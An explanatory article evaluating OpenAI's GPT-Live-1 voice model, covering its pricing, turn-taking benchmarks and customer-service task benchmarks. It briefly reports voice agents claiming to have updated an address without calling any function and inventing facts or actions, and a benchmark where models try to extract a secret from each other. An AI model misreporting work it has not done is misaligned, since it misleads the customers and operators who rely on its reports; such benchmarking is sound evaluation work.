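At $0.05 a minute, the voice part of a six-minute call costs $0.30. The backend cost depends on which model is used and how much work it does. Suppose Rowan delegates four times and the backend model runs twice each time. If each run takes in 3,000 tokens and produces 400, including any reasoning, the call uses 24,000 input tokens and 3,200 output tokens. The table uses OpenAI's standard prices, without discounts for repeated text. The Luna prices come from a slightly earlier list than the GPT-6.2 prices.

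| Backend model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Backend cost | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.004 | $0.304 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.08 | $0.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.32 | $0.62 |

With Luna, the backend adds about 1% to the price of the voice. With Astra, it costs more than the voice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live usage and costs* points out that a more expensive backend can pay for itself by shortening the call. In this example, Sol costs 7.6 cents more than Luna, so it would have to shorten the call by about a minute and a half to break even. Astra costs 31.6 cents more, which exceeds the whole voice charge, so it makes sense only if it completes tasks that Luna would get wrong.

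OpenAI charges for the whole time the session is active, including silence and time spent waiting for the backend. In a six-minute call, 90 seconds of silence costs 7.5 cents, a quarter of the voice charge. Standby helps only with long gaps, because a three-second wait for the backend is shorter than the minimum idle time.

Muting the microphone doesn't end the session. If the application mutes a caller for two minutes while she looks for her washing machine's serial number, those minutes cost 10 cents at the full rate. They would cost about 4.5 cents if standby started after 10 seconds.

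For longer breaks, the developer can close the session and start a new one when the caller returns, but a closed session can't detect the caller's return. Opening sessions too early can also waste money. OpenAI charges for 15 seconds when a session is created over WebRTC, then credits that charge toward the call once it starts. If a website creates a session for each of 1,000 visitors and none starts a conversation, the charge could reach $12.50.

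### Is it cheaper than GPT-Realtime-2.1?

OpenAI bills the turn-based GPT-Realtime-2.1 by the token. A minute of the caller's speech is 600 tokens and costs about 1.9 cents. A minute of the agent's speech is 1,200 tokens, billed at a higher rate, and costs about 7.7 cents. Silence normally costs nothing because the turn detector filters it out. GPT-Live-1 costs 5 cents a minute in each case, so GPT-Realtime-2.1 is cheaper when the caller does most of the talking and can be more expensive when the agent does.

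GPT-Realtime-2.1 also reprocesses the entire conversation for every reply. OpenAI charges much less for cached text and audio but doesn't guarantee that the cache will work every time.

Suppose the six-minute call has 20 exchanges, with 2.5 minutes of speech from the caller, 2 minutes from the agent and 1.5 minutes of silence. The instructions take up 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,400 tokens of text, 400 for the words of its replies and 1,000 for reasoning and function calls. At current prices, with everything repeated coming from the cache, the call costs about $0.29:

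| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The caller's speech (1,500 tokens) | $0.048 |
| The agent's speech (2,400 tokens) | $0.154 |
| Text the model writes (1,400 tokens) | $0.034 |
| First reading of the instructions (2,000 tokens) | $0.008 |
| Rereading the instructions and conversation (about 79,000 tokens) | $0.032 |
| A separate transcript of the caller's speech | $0.011 |

This is almost the same as the $0.30 cost of GPT-Live-1 with Luna. But if the cache never worked, the rereading alone would cost about $1.35 and the whole call about $1.60. GPT-Live-1's voice charge is much easier to predict because it depends only on the length of the call.

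GPT-Live-1 compares better on price in longer calls, because GPT-Realtime-2.1 has more to reread each time. At the same pace, a half-hour call would cost about $1.75 with GPT-Realtime-2.1, even with a perfect cache, and $1.52 with GPT-Live-1 and Luna.

Developers who mainly want a low price can use GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, with which the six-minute call would cost about 9 cents. However, OpenAI warns that its mini voice models are worse at following instructions and calling functions. OpenAI's price list has no mini version of GPT-Live for developers, so full duplex costs them about three times as much as the cheapest turn-based model.

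## How well it converses

Developers who pay for full duplex are mainly paying for better timing. Timing involves several separate skills, so an average score across them can hide a serious failure in one.

Suppose a researcher tests two agents on five of these skills, with ten cases of each. The first agent never stops talking, and the second does the right thing six times out of ten, whatever the user does.

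| What the user does | What the agent should do | Agent that never stops talking | Agent that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in mid-sentence | Wait | 0 | 6 |
| Finishes a question | Reply promptly | 10 | 6 |
| Interrupts | Stop and respond | 0 | 6 |
| Says "mhmm" | Keep talking | 10 | 6 |
| Speaks to someone else | Keep talking | 10 | 6 |
| Total out of 50 | | 30 | 30 |

Both agents score 60%, although nobody could hold a conversation with the first. The first agent also gets full marks for prompt replies if the test only checks whether it is speaking soon after the question ends.

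*People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) compares its results with two imaginary agents, one that always speaks and one that never does. This makes it easier to recognize real systems with a similar profile, such as MiniCPM-o, which had mostly learned to keep talking.

### The Full-Duplex-Bench tests

OpenAI measures GPT-Live-1's timing with Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of public tests. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how the series developed.

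Version 1 plays recorded speech to the system and tests how it handles pauses, the ends of turns and interruptions, and whether it produces backchannels. Its main measure is the takeover rate, the share of cases in which the system starts a turn. This rate should be low during a pause and high after a finished question. An agent that never stops talking would have a rate of 100% in both cases, so measuring them separately would reveal the problem. The test also measures how quickly the system starts to reply. Some of the recordings are synthetic, and others come from real conversations.

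*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) adds speech that overlaps with the system's own. The user may interrupt, say "mhmm" or speak to someone else, or there may be other voices in the background. To do well on all four, a system has to stop for interruptions and keep talking through the other three.

Recordings can't react to what the system says. If it asks "Which street?" during a pause, the recorded speaker carries on, while a real person might stop and answer. Version 2 therefore uses a live examiner, OpenAI's own GPT-Realtime. It talks with the system over several turns, asks follow-up questions and can interrupt, but it works through a fixed sequence of stages. According to Kim and colleagues, the designers restricted how the examiner could behave because they found that small changes in its pacing had a large effect on the scores. Version 3 goes back to recordings, this time of human speakers,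 and adds tool use.

### OpenAI's own measurements

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large improvements in turn-taking latency and "interactive behavior". One chart in the announcement covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, the subjects of the benchmark's version 1. Another covers the four kinds of overlap in version 1.5, and a third shows how quickly replies start.

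Secondary reports of the release give "interactivity" scores of 80.1% for GPT-Live-1 and 45.4% for GPT-Realtime-2.1. The difference is 34.7 points, so these scores alone can't be the source of the 30-point figure. They most likely come from the overlap tests, where GPT-Realtime-2.1 should do badly because, by default, it cancels its reply when its speech detector picks up any voice.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and compared the new model only with its own previous one. It doesn't describe the prompts, the number of trials or the network connection, and the connection matters a great deal.

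Turn-based models can rank highly on this kind of test. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ranks models on a selection of cases from versions 1 and 1.5. GPT-Realtime-2, the turn-based predecessor of GPT-Realtime-2.1, led that ranking when OpenAI released it, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the publisher of The Batch. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since a model can lead a ranking with a mediocre score if its competitors do worse. But it suggests that full duplex didn't guarantee a good score.

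### What people preferred

For the July launch, OpenAI had people compare the new models with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. The raters judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and gave an overall preference. They preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, how it recruited them or what they talked about. The sample size matters most for comparing the two new models. With 100 comparisons for each model, the margin of error would be about 8 points for GPT-Live-1 and 9 for the mini, so the gap of 6.5 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 each, the margins would be about 3 points and the gap would probably be real. The preference for GPT-Live-1 over Advanced Voice Mode would be clear in either case.

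Raters could probably also tell which system was new, because only GPT-Live-1 says "mhmm" while they talk. Advanced Voice Mode was a weak baseline because it uses a much older model.

People may also prefer a voice agent that completes fewer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks voice models by blind preference after live conversations on subjects such as booking a dental appointment. In one version of the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting scored 1046 and OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025 scored 944. Such a gap usually means that people would prefer Gemini about 64% of the time. But Gemini completed only 75% of its tasks, while GPT Realtime completed 89%. Each result is based on about 750 samples.

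OpenAI also quotes an early evaluation by Speak, which makes a spoken language tutor. Speak found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think and interrupted them almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did.

This result is plausible, because people speaking a foreign language often pause to search for words. But the announcement doesn't give the number of lessons or learners, define an interruption, or state how long a silence the older systems waited for before replying. If that wait was short, Speak could have prevented many interruptions just by lengthening it, though replies would have been slower. OpenAI also doesn't report how long learners waited for an answer once they had finished speaking, which would help in judging the result.

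### An outside test of GPT-Live-1

Of the four outside studies from the second half of 2026 that test conversational timing in detail, only *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes GPT-Live-1. It recorded the model on September 11, the day after OpenAI released it to developers, and also tested GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, three open full-duplex models and a simulated cascade.

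All seven systems received the same synthetic user speech. In a typical pause test, the user says "So I was thinking about …", stays silent for 1.5 seconds and continues "… maybe repainting the living room this weekend". The system fails if it starts making any sound during the silence. In the test of how promptly it replies, the system has to start its reply between 0.05 seconds before the question ends and 2.5 seconds after.

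The table shows the share of cases each system passed, out of 20 for the system's own backchannels and up to 30 for each of the other tests. Because GPT-Live-1's server reports its own clock, the researchers could also work out when the model spoke, excluding network delay.

| Test | GPT-Live-1, as the user hears it | GPT-Live-1, without network delay | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Cascade |
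|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits through a pause | 77% | 7% | 87% | 46% | 0% |
| Replies on time | 97% | 27% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Responds to an interruption | 93% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| Continues after the user's "mhmm" | 97% | 97% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Produces its own backchannels | 60% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| All timing tests | 86% | 56% | 70% | 77% | 49% |

GPT-Live-1 had the highest overall score of the seven systems when scored on what the user hears. It beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 most clearly at handling a listener's "mhmm", which derailed the turn-based model in half of its answers and GPT-Live-1 in only one of 30. Network delay didn't affect this result. The cascade did even better, but only because it doesn't listen while it speaks, which also explains why it handled interruptions so badly.

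The three commercial systems performed similarly on interruptions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the interruption typically came 2.9 seconds into GPT-Live-1's reply but less than a second into the other two systems' replies. Gemini passed all its cases whether the interruption came early or late, so the difference in timing may not matter much.

The pause results are harder to interpret because the sound from GPT-Live-1 reached the researchers about 1.5 seconds late, which is also the length of the pause. If the user stops talking at 0 seconds and the model starts to speak at 0.4, the user hears it at about 1.9 seconds, when she has already resumed. No sound began during the pause, so the case can count as a pass even though the model talked over the rest of her sentence. On the server's clock, GPT-Live-1 spoke in 28 of the 30 pauses.

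GPT-Realtime-2.1 probably also benefited from delay. Its detector ended a turn after half a second of silence, so it must have ended most of these turns during the pause. Its server doesn't report clock times, so He and colleagues couldn't calculate how much the model's score would fall.

Most of the delay seems to come from the researchers' setup, which sent the audio through a proxy. A user with a faster connection would hear GPT-Live-1 start earlier, and its performance for that user should fall between the two columns.

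The lower figures may understate how well GPT-Live-1 converses. The researchers had told all three commercial systems to interrupt and correct mistakes if the user asked for grammar corrections. Nobody asked for them in the pause test, but GPT-Live-1 sometimes interrupted with remarks such as "You don't need a comma". The instruction may have made it too eager to interrupt, but the researchers haven't run the test without it.

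The rule for prompt replies is also strict. In 21 of 30 cases, GPT-Live-1 began 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the question ended. According to research cited by He et al., people typically start replying about 0.15 seconds before the other speaker finishes, so some of these early starts would sound normal. A listener can usually understand a question like "What's the capital of France?" before the last syllable.

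Even so, the pause results are hard to reconcile with Speak's. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because a tutoring company would presumably tell the model to give learners time. Real learners also hesitate audibly, with drawn-out words and "um", whereas the researchers inserted silence into a synthetic sentence.

### When a slow system looks patient

Bastani and Modarressi found the same effect of delay in other systems, but did not test either version of GPT-Live. They had each system take one person's place in 176 unscripted conversations between two people. They recorded what the system did at 300 points where the speaker had paused and the listener had stayed silent.

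| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime, 0.3-second threshold | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, 0.5-second threshold | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |

xAI's Grok Voice spoke during the fewest pauses because it was slow to reply. It almost always replied to a pause, but it typically took 3.9 seconds to start and the typical pause lasted about one second, so its reply usually arrived while the person was talking again.

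OpenAI's more sophisticated turn detector had a similar problem when set to wait the longest. With this setting, GPT Realtime spoke during only 6% of the pauses, but for 88% of them it spoke after the person had resumed, typically six seconds after the pause ended. Only the full-duplex models, PersonaPlex and Moshi, regularly said nothing.

We can't predict from these results how GPT-Live-1 would do. The commercial systems almost always spoke because a detector triggered a reply after each silence, and GPT-Live-1 has no such detector. The standard is also debatable, since one person's silence counts as the right answer. When people listened again to 20 of the pauses labeled silent, they heard a backchannel in seven, so a quiet "mhmm" from the system might have been natural.

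A system can start speaking at the right moment and still be tiring to talk to if its replies are too long. In the same study, when the speaker had finished, GPT Realtime's typical reply lasted about 3.5 times as long as the person's turn, and Grok's lasted 1.4 times as long.

### Asking for different manners

Good timing depends on the agent's job. A tutor may need to interrupt a mistake early, while a counselor should hardly interrupt at all. Tang and colleagues built Instruct-FD to test whether systems change their timing when told to. Many of its 912 cases, which cover 29 kinds of situation, combine the same conversation with different instructions. The researchers also ran each conversation without an instruction to see how systems behave by default.

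Gemini Live followed 64.4% of the instructions, PersonaPlex 47.0% and Fun-Audio-Chat 46.2%. The other three systems scored between 11% and 36%. GPT-Live-1 was not among the six systems tested. Tang and colleagues excluded GPT-Realtime because its interface relies on the user's software to signal an interruption.

Instructions made a large difference in some situations. Gemini produced suitable backchannels in 50% of cases when told to and in 7.5% otherwise. In other situations, it seemed unable to change its behavior. When users signaled that they weren't finished, it gave a backchannel in 92% of cases when told to, but stayed silent in only 8% when told to listen silently.

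Every system was poor at interrupting on request, with success rates from 1.7% to 11.7%. GPT-Live-1 had the same difficulty in InteractionBench. The user asked each system to correct grammar mistakes immediately and then said things like "Yesterday I go to the market". None of the seven systems made a correction within the required 0.05 to 0.3 seconds after the mistake, which few human teachers could manage either. Even when He and colleagues counted any correction made while the user was still talking, GPT-Live-1 succeeded in only two of ten cases.

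InteractionBench also tested whether a system would stay silent while the user thought aloud and then answer correctly when asked for help. GPT-Live-1 and Gemini each passed seven of the ten cases and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed eight, but ten cases are too few to rank the three systems. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Voice stays quiet if the user asks it to, which is a stronger claim than GPT-Live-1's result supports.

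When asked to whisper, GPT-Live-1 did so in only two cases out of ten, while Gemini did so in eight. Its answers suited what a user's whisper or shout implied in nine cases out of ten. But when the user whispered that a baby had just fallen asleep, the model answered at its normal volume.

### GPT-Live-1 and Google's models

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is the Google model that outside researchers have compared most directly with GPT-Live-1. In InteractionBench, GPT-Live-1 coped better with "mhmm" and seemed to wait through more pauses, though delay makes the pause result uncertain. The two were about equal in conversations of 22 to 24 turns. Of 52 questions that depended on earlier turns, such as which store to visit when the user had never named one, Gemini answered 46 properly and GPT-Live-1 answered 44.

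GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored only 35, but in 10 of its 17 failures it didn't reply at all. A Google model wrote these conversations and graded the answers, which could have favored Gemini slightly.

Google has since released newer models. Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Live scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' overall speech index in September, just ahead of GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra as its backend, at 81.5. The index covers reasoning and task completion as well as conversation, and GPT-Live-1's result in the task test rests on a single trial, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The 1.1-point difference is therefore very weak evidence of which model is easier to talk to.

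Response speed alone is also a poor guide. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a time to first audio of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, a still newer model, and 0.04 seconds for Raon SpeechChat, an open full-duplex model. Raon is the fastest on the list, but in the experiments by Kim and colleagues it also talked the most when its role was to hold back.

There is less evidence about GPT-Live-1.1. 自由時報 gives no scores for how it handles pauses or interruptions, and none of the four outside studies tested it.

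### Does a score belong to the model or to the pair?

Nearly all these tests measure one side of a conversation. Kim and colleagues argue that this can't work properly, because turn-taking depends on both speakers. For example, whether an interruption succeeds depends partly on whether the other person stops talking. If they're right, a model tested with one fixed partner may score differently with another.

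The DyaFDB benchmark tests this by connecting two full-duplex models directly, so that each one's speech becomes the other's input. It gives the models roles in 140 scenarios, which include cooperative tasks, such as pooling information to choose a rehearsal room, and competitive ones, such as trying to extract a secret from the other model. The researchers recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations between PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon, including some between two copies of the same model. They did not test GPT-Live-1 or 1.1.

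They then calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from the model and how much from its partner. The model accounted for 74% of the variation in how often it broke into pauses. The partner accounted for 65% of the variation in how often the model took the turn when the partner had finished, and all three models took the turn far more often after MiniCPM-o than after the others. Backchannels depended heavily on the pairing. PersonaPlex produced many more with Raon than any model did in any other pairing, while two copies of MiniCPM-o produced almost none.

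The partner also affected how well a model did its job. Raon revealed its secret in 39% of conversations with one attacker and 63% with another. A test with only one attacker would not have shown this difference.

Recordings are a reasonable way to test whether a model waits through a speaker's pauses, since that depends mostly on the model itself. They are a weaker test of how it replies and handles interruptions, because they cover only the ways of finishing or interrupting that were recorded. For example, a model that answers promptly after a clearly read synthetic question may hesitate when a caller trails off with "so, yeah, Friday, or …".

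The percentages depend on the choice of models. With only three, one unusual partner can make the choice of partner look important in general, and MiniCPM-o is unusual because it decides only about once a second whether to speak. People may also vary less than these models do, or in different ways. Scripted audio makes it easier to compare systems and repeat a test, because every system gets the same words at nearly the same moments. Testing each system with several partners would keep some of that consistency and show how much its score varies with the partner.

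A voice agent may also change how people talk to it. In OpenAI's September announcement, Yelp's technology chief, Alex Levy, says that callers have been speaking in fuller, more natural sentences since Yelp began using GPT-Live-1. He gives no figures. If he is right, part of the improvement is in how callers speak, which a test that plays the same recording to every system can't measure.

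## How well it completes tasks

A caller can have a natural conversation with an agent that still fails to book her restaurant table, so task tests check what the agent did as well as what it said.

### From a spoken request to a database record

OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents follows one restaurant booking through the whole system. The caller wants a table for two at 7 p.m. in the name of Maya, on "August 7—sorry, August 6". Four things then have to go right:

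1. GPT-Live-1 catches the correction and delegates the request.
2. The backend calls the function `create_reservation` with Maya's name, August 6, 7 p.m. and a party of two.
3. The application runs the function, which adds the reservation to the restaurant's database.
4. GPT-Live-1 confirms the booking, but only after the function has succeeded.

The test program then checks for exactly one reservation, on August 6. The agent fails if it booked August 7, booked twice or confirmed the table too early. In another OpenAI test case, the caller only asks whether a table is free, and the agent fails if it books one.

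### Calls from a simulated customer

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The tasks come from an older test for text agents. Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind both tests, says they use the same tools, policies and grading program, so a voice agent's score can be compared directly with a text model's.

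A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the caller, and a text-to-speech program gives it one of seven voices. The conversation advances 200 milliseconds at a time, and each side sends that much sound per step. The test's clock can stop while GPT-4.1 generates the caller's words, so the delay doesn't add silence to the call.

Ray and colleagues base the task score on whether the shop's database ends up as it should and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. A language model judges the second. The database check matters because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In one simulation, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any function. Conversational mistakes are recorded separately. In a call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address, Google's Gemini Live interrupted the customer in the middle of the word "problems" to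 greet them. Later, when the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else, Gemini answered, "Sure, take your time."

Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that exchanges the puzzle but forgets the address fails. The overall score is the average of the three domain scores. The airline domain has fewer tasks, so each one counts more than twice as much as a retail or telecom task.

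The table compares GPT-5, using text, with GPT-Realtime-1.5, a turn-based OpenAI voice model from February 2026. The "clean" calls have American accents and no background noise or interruptions. The "realistic" calls add noise, lost audio, varied accents, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-Realtime-1.5, clean | GPT-Realtime-1.5, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
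| Retail | 114 | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 50 | 83% | 48% | 40% |
| Telecom | 114 | 90% | 28% | 21% |
| Average | | 85% | 49% | 35% |

Full duplex and a strong backend should help with different problems. In retail, the voice model came within 10 points of GPT-5 on clean calls but lost 26 points under realistic conditions. Interruptions, coughs and similar events alone lowered its score by 14 points, and accents alone lowered it by 11. The model reacted to nearly every "mhmm", cough and aside. GPT-Live-1 handles at least the "mhmm" much better, so better timing could recover some of the 14 points.

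Reasoning seems to be the main difficulty in the telecom tasks. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, completed only 34% of them by text, where mishearing is impossible. Passing the work to a reasoning model should help much more here than better timing.

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that text models or agents on clean calls could usually do. The agent caused 77 of the failures and the simulated caller caused 14. Of the agents' errors, 29 were logic errors, 26 were transcription errors and 12 were invented facts or actions. The most common obstacle was authentication: agents misheard names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1.1 recognizes letters and digits better, which should help with this problem. A stronger backend would not help.

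Pass@1 doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that scores 60% may have a 60% chance of success at every task, in which case the chance that it succeeds for all of four callers with the same request is 0.6 to the fourth power, or 13%. Or it may always succeed at 60% of the tasks and always fail at the rest, in which case the figure for four callers is also 60%. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a voice-agent benchmark, distinguishes these cases with Pass^k, a measure of how often all k attempts succeed, which it adopts from the original text test. A business could send the tasks that always fail to its staff, but it couldn't do much about an agent that fails at random.

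### First place on τ³

τ³-Bench, also written Tau3, is a larger collection that includes τ-Voice. Barres, who co-wrote *τ-Voice*, dates its release to March 18, 2026. According to Sierra, it also contains corrections to older tasks and a new test in which agents have to search a company's internal documents.

That test, *τ-Knowledge*, simulates customer support at a financial technology company. During a live conversation, the agent has to find the right policy among many documents, combine it with the customer's account data and take the right action. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't complete the task. The test is hard even for text agents. After testing Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of headroom, which implies that the best score at the time was around 37%.

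In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on τ³ when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. It used this pair for both the three customer-service domains and a spoken version of the 97 banking tasks. With so few banking tasks, a score near 35% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a narrow lead could easily be due to chance.

Scores for other voice models show how much the result can depend on who runs the test. Claw Times reported one set of τ-Voice results, and BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* covers a separate run of the same 278 tasks by Artificial Analysis.

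| Voice model | Score reported by Claw Times | Artificial Analysis' run, reported by BestHub |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | not reported | 39.8% |

xAI's Grok leads in both runs, but its scores differ by 15 points, and Gemini and GPT-Realtime-1.5 change places. A company that compares its own run with scores from somebody else's can gain or lose several places without any change in its model. The ranking also dates from September, and Google has released newer voice models since.

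τ-Voice results are harder to apply to GPT-Live-1 because the test can stop its clock, while the model needs a continuous stream of audio. OpenAI's evaluation guide warns that a test program can't pause between exchanges. OpenAI presumably had to adapt the test, but its announcement doesn't explain how.

The simulated caller is also more patient than a real one, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, and the shop's functions return their results instantly. An agent can therefore respond slowly without losing points, which helps a system that sends its hard work to a slow, powerful backend. A real caller may hang up if every answer takes ten seconds.

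### The July results

At the July launch, OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on three tests. GPT-Live-1 used GPT-5.5 Instant as its backend on the Instant setting, and GPT-5.5 Thinking at medium or high reasoning effort on the Medium and High settings. GPT-Live-1 mini always used GPT-5.5 Instant.

GPQA tests expert-level biology, chemistry and physics. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 on High scored 84.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, they scored 75.2% and 0.7%, respectively.

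These are large improvements for people who talk to ChatGPT, but most of the gain probably comes from GPT-5.5. Answering a chemistry question doesn't require interruptions or backchannels. The voice model has to hear the question correctly, pass it to GPT-5.5 to solve and report the answer, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had to solve it itself. OpenAI could give GPT-5.5 the same questions in writing and compare the scores to measure how much accuracy is lost by going through the voice model.

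OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 outperformed Advanced Voice Mode on the remaining test, an internal variant of the τ³ telecom tasks. This test was closer to a phone call, with a customized simulated caller powered by OpenAI's latest reasoning models.

The choice of simulated caller matters more in telecom than in other domains because telecom callers also have tools to use. For example, the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a phone setting. *DuplexWorld* reports that text agents' Pass@1 fell by 18 to 25 points when they had to guide a user rather than act alone. A more capable caller should follow instructions better and raise any agent's score. It should also cause fewer failures itself, which would make the comparison with Advanced Voice Mode more reliable. But the result would not be comparable with τ-Voice scores from the standard caller.

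### Requests with hesitations and corrections

The simulated callers in τ-Voice can say "um", but their voices are synthetic. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only recordings of real people, whose speech contains five kinds of disfluency, such as hesitations and self-corrections. Each of its 100 requests needs one or more function calls, in travel, finance, housing or online shopping. In 21 of them, the speaker changes their mind partway through, as Maya's caller did, and these were the hardest for every system.

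This test checks the agent's function calls rather than a database. To pass, the agent must make exactly the right calls with every detail correct. The functions are stand-ins that return fixed results.

Ji and colleagues list the published scores of six systems alongside the scores of their own system, Gander, whose backend ran on GPT-5.6. "Choice of functions" is an F1 score, which falls when an agent leaves out a needed call or makes an unnecessary one.

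| System | Choice of functions | Correct details | Satisfactory spoken answer | Pass@1 | Spoke too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 88% | 68% | 79% | 60% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 82% | 59% | 72% | 54% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 79% | 59% | 55% | 49% | 14.1% |
| Cascade with GPT-4o | 80% | 56% | 60% | 45% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 80% | 54% | 62% | 43% | 25.5% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 79% | 51% | 51% | 41% | 47.9% |
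| Gander | 76% | 50% | 49% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Gander's backend alone, from a transcript | 93% | 59% | 74% | 52% | – |

Every system was better at choosing functions than at filling in the details. Gander interrupted least but completed the fewest tasks, so interrupting less doesn't guarantee that a system will complete more tasks. The test had only 100 requests, so small differences mean little. Gander and Ultravox are one request apart, and even GPT-Realtime's six-point lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

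OpenAI ran GPT-Live-1 on this benchmark with Terra, another of its text models, as the backend, at low reasoning effort. It graded the function calls and the spoken answers separately, which is useful because the voice model can report a result badly even when the backend makes the right call.

OpenAI's September results are harder to combine because they used different backends. The τ³ ranking is for GPT-Live-1 with Astra at medium effort, while the results on hesitant speech are with Terra at low effort. Developers therefore can't tell from these tests how well the agent would perform on τ³ with Terra, or how it would handle hesitant speech with Astra.

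### Which model earned the score?

Each of these scores measures a pair of models working together. If GPT-Live-1 with Astra beats Grok, it may be because GPT-Live-1 understands callers better, because Astra reasons better, or both. A developer who plans to use a cheaper backend needs to know how much each model contributes.

To find out, a researcher would run the same tasks with two voice models and two backends, in every combination, and also give each backend accurate written transcripts. The results might look like this invented example:

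| | Weaker backend | Stronger backend |
|---|---|---|
| Backend alone, from transcripts | 60% | 80% |
| Voice model A | 50% | 70% |
| Voice model B | 40% | 45% |

Reading across a row shows what a better backend adds, and reading down a column shows what a better voice model adds. The stronger backend adds 20 points with model A but only 5 with model B, perhaps because B often fails to delegate or gets names wrong. The backend's contribution therefore depends on the voice model, and a developer using model B would gain little by paying for the stronger backend.

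Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of voice models and backends for GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's July tests provide part of one. GPT-Live-1 on Instant and GPT-Live-1 mini shared a backend, so any difference in their results should come from the voice models. Differences between GPT-Live-1 on Instant and on High should come from the backend. The telecom tasks would be the most informative, because GPQA and BrowseComp involve so little conversation.

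Ji and colleagues came closest with another system, Gander. Its backend alone beat the whole system by 12 points on Pass@1 and by 25 points on satisfactory answers. The larger gap for satisfactory answers suggests that much of what the backend got right was lost when the system relayed it to the user, though errors in transcribing Gander's speech for grading may account for part of the gap. The backend also failed nearly half the requests on its own, and a perfect voice model wouldn't have prevented those failures.

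In the Duopra experiments, changing only the backend moved the completion rate by less than five points. But a stronger backend may matter more in long telecom tasks than in Duopra's mostly short requests.

Another approach is to test the voice model's share of the work directly. Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, did this for speech recognition in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* It compared GPT-Live-1's transcripts with those of two speech-to-text services, Azure and Deepgram. In tests with spoken codes in English and German, GPT-Live-1's transcript matched what the model passed to the backend, apart from capital letters and punctuation. Parloa could therefore use the transcript to measure what GPT-Live-1 had understood, whatever the backend did next.

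A capable text model can also make up for a crude voice system on some tasks. InteractionBench gave seven systems 50 short spoken tasks, such as logic puzzles and counting down to an agreed word. The cascade passed 38, more than any other system, although it had the second-worst timing and used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old language model. The cascade had some help, because in these tasks it received each of the user's turns whole and so couldn't interrupt.

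### What task scores leave out

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews 136 studies published up to October 2, 2026. Of the 91 that evaluate voice agents, only 13 check a database, another outside record or a log of the actions carried out. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the coding covers only what each paper states and an AI assistant drafted many of the codes.

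An agent can score much higher when a test checks less of its work. NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat scored 82.5% for choosing the right functions, but only 33.0% when every call and detail had to be correct. If a caller wants a table on August 6, an agent that picks the booking function but enters August 7 hasn't helped them.

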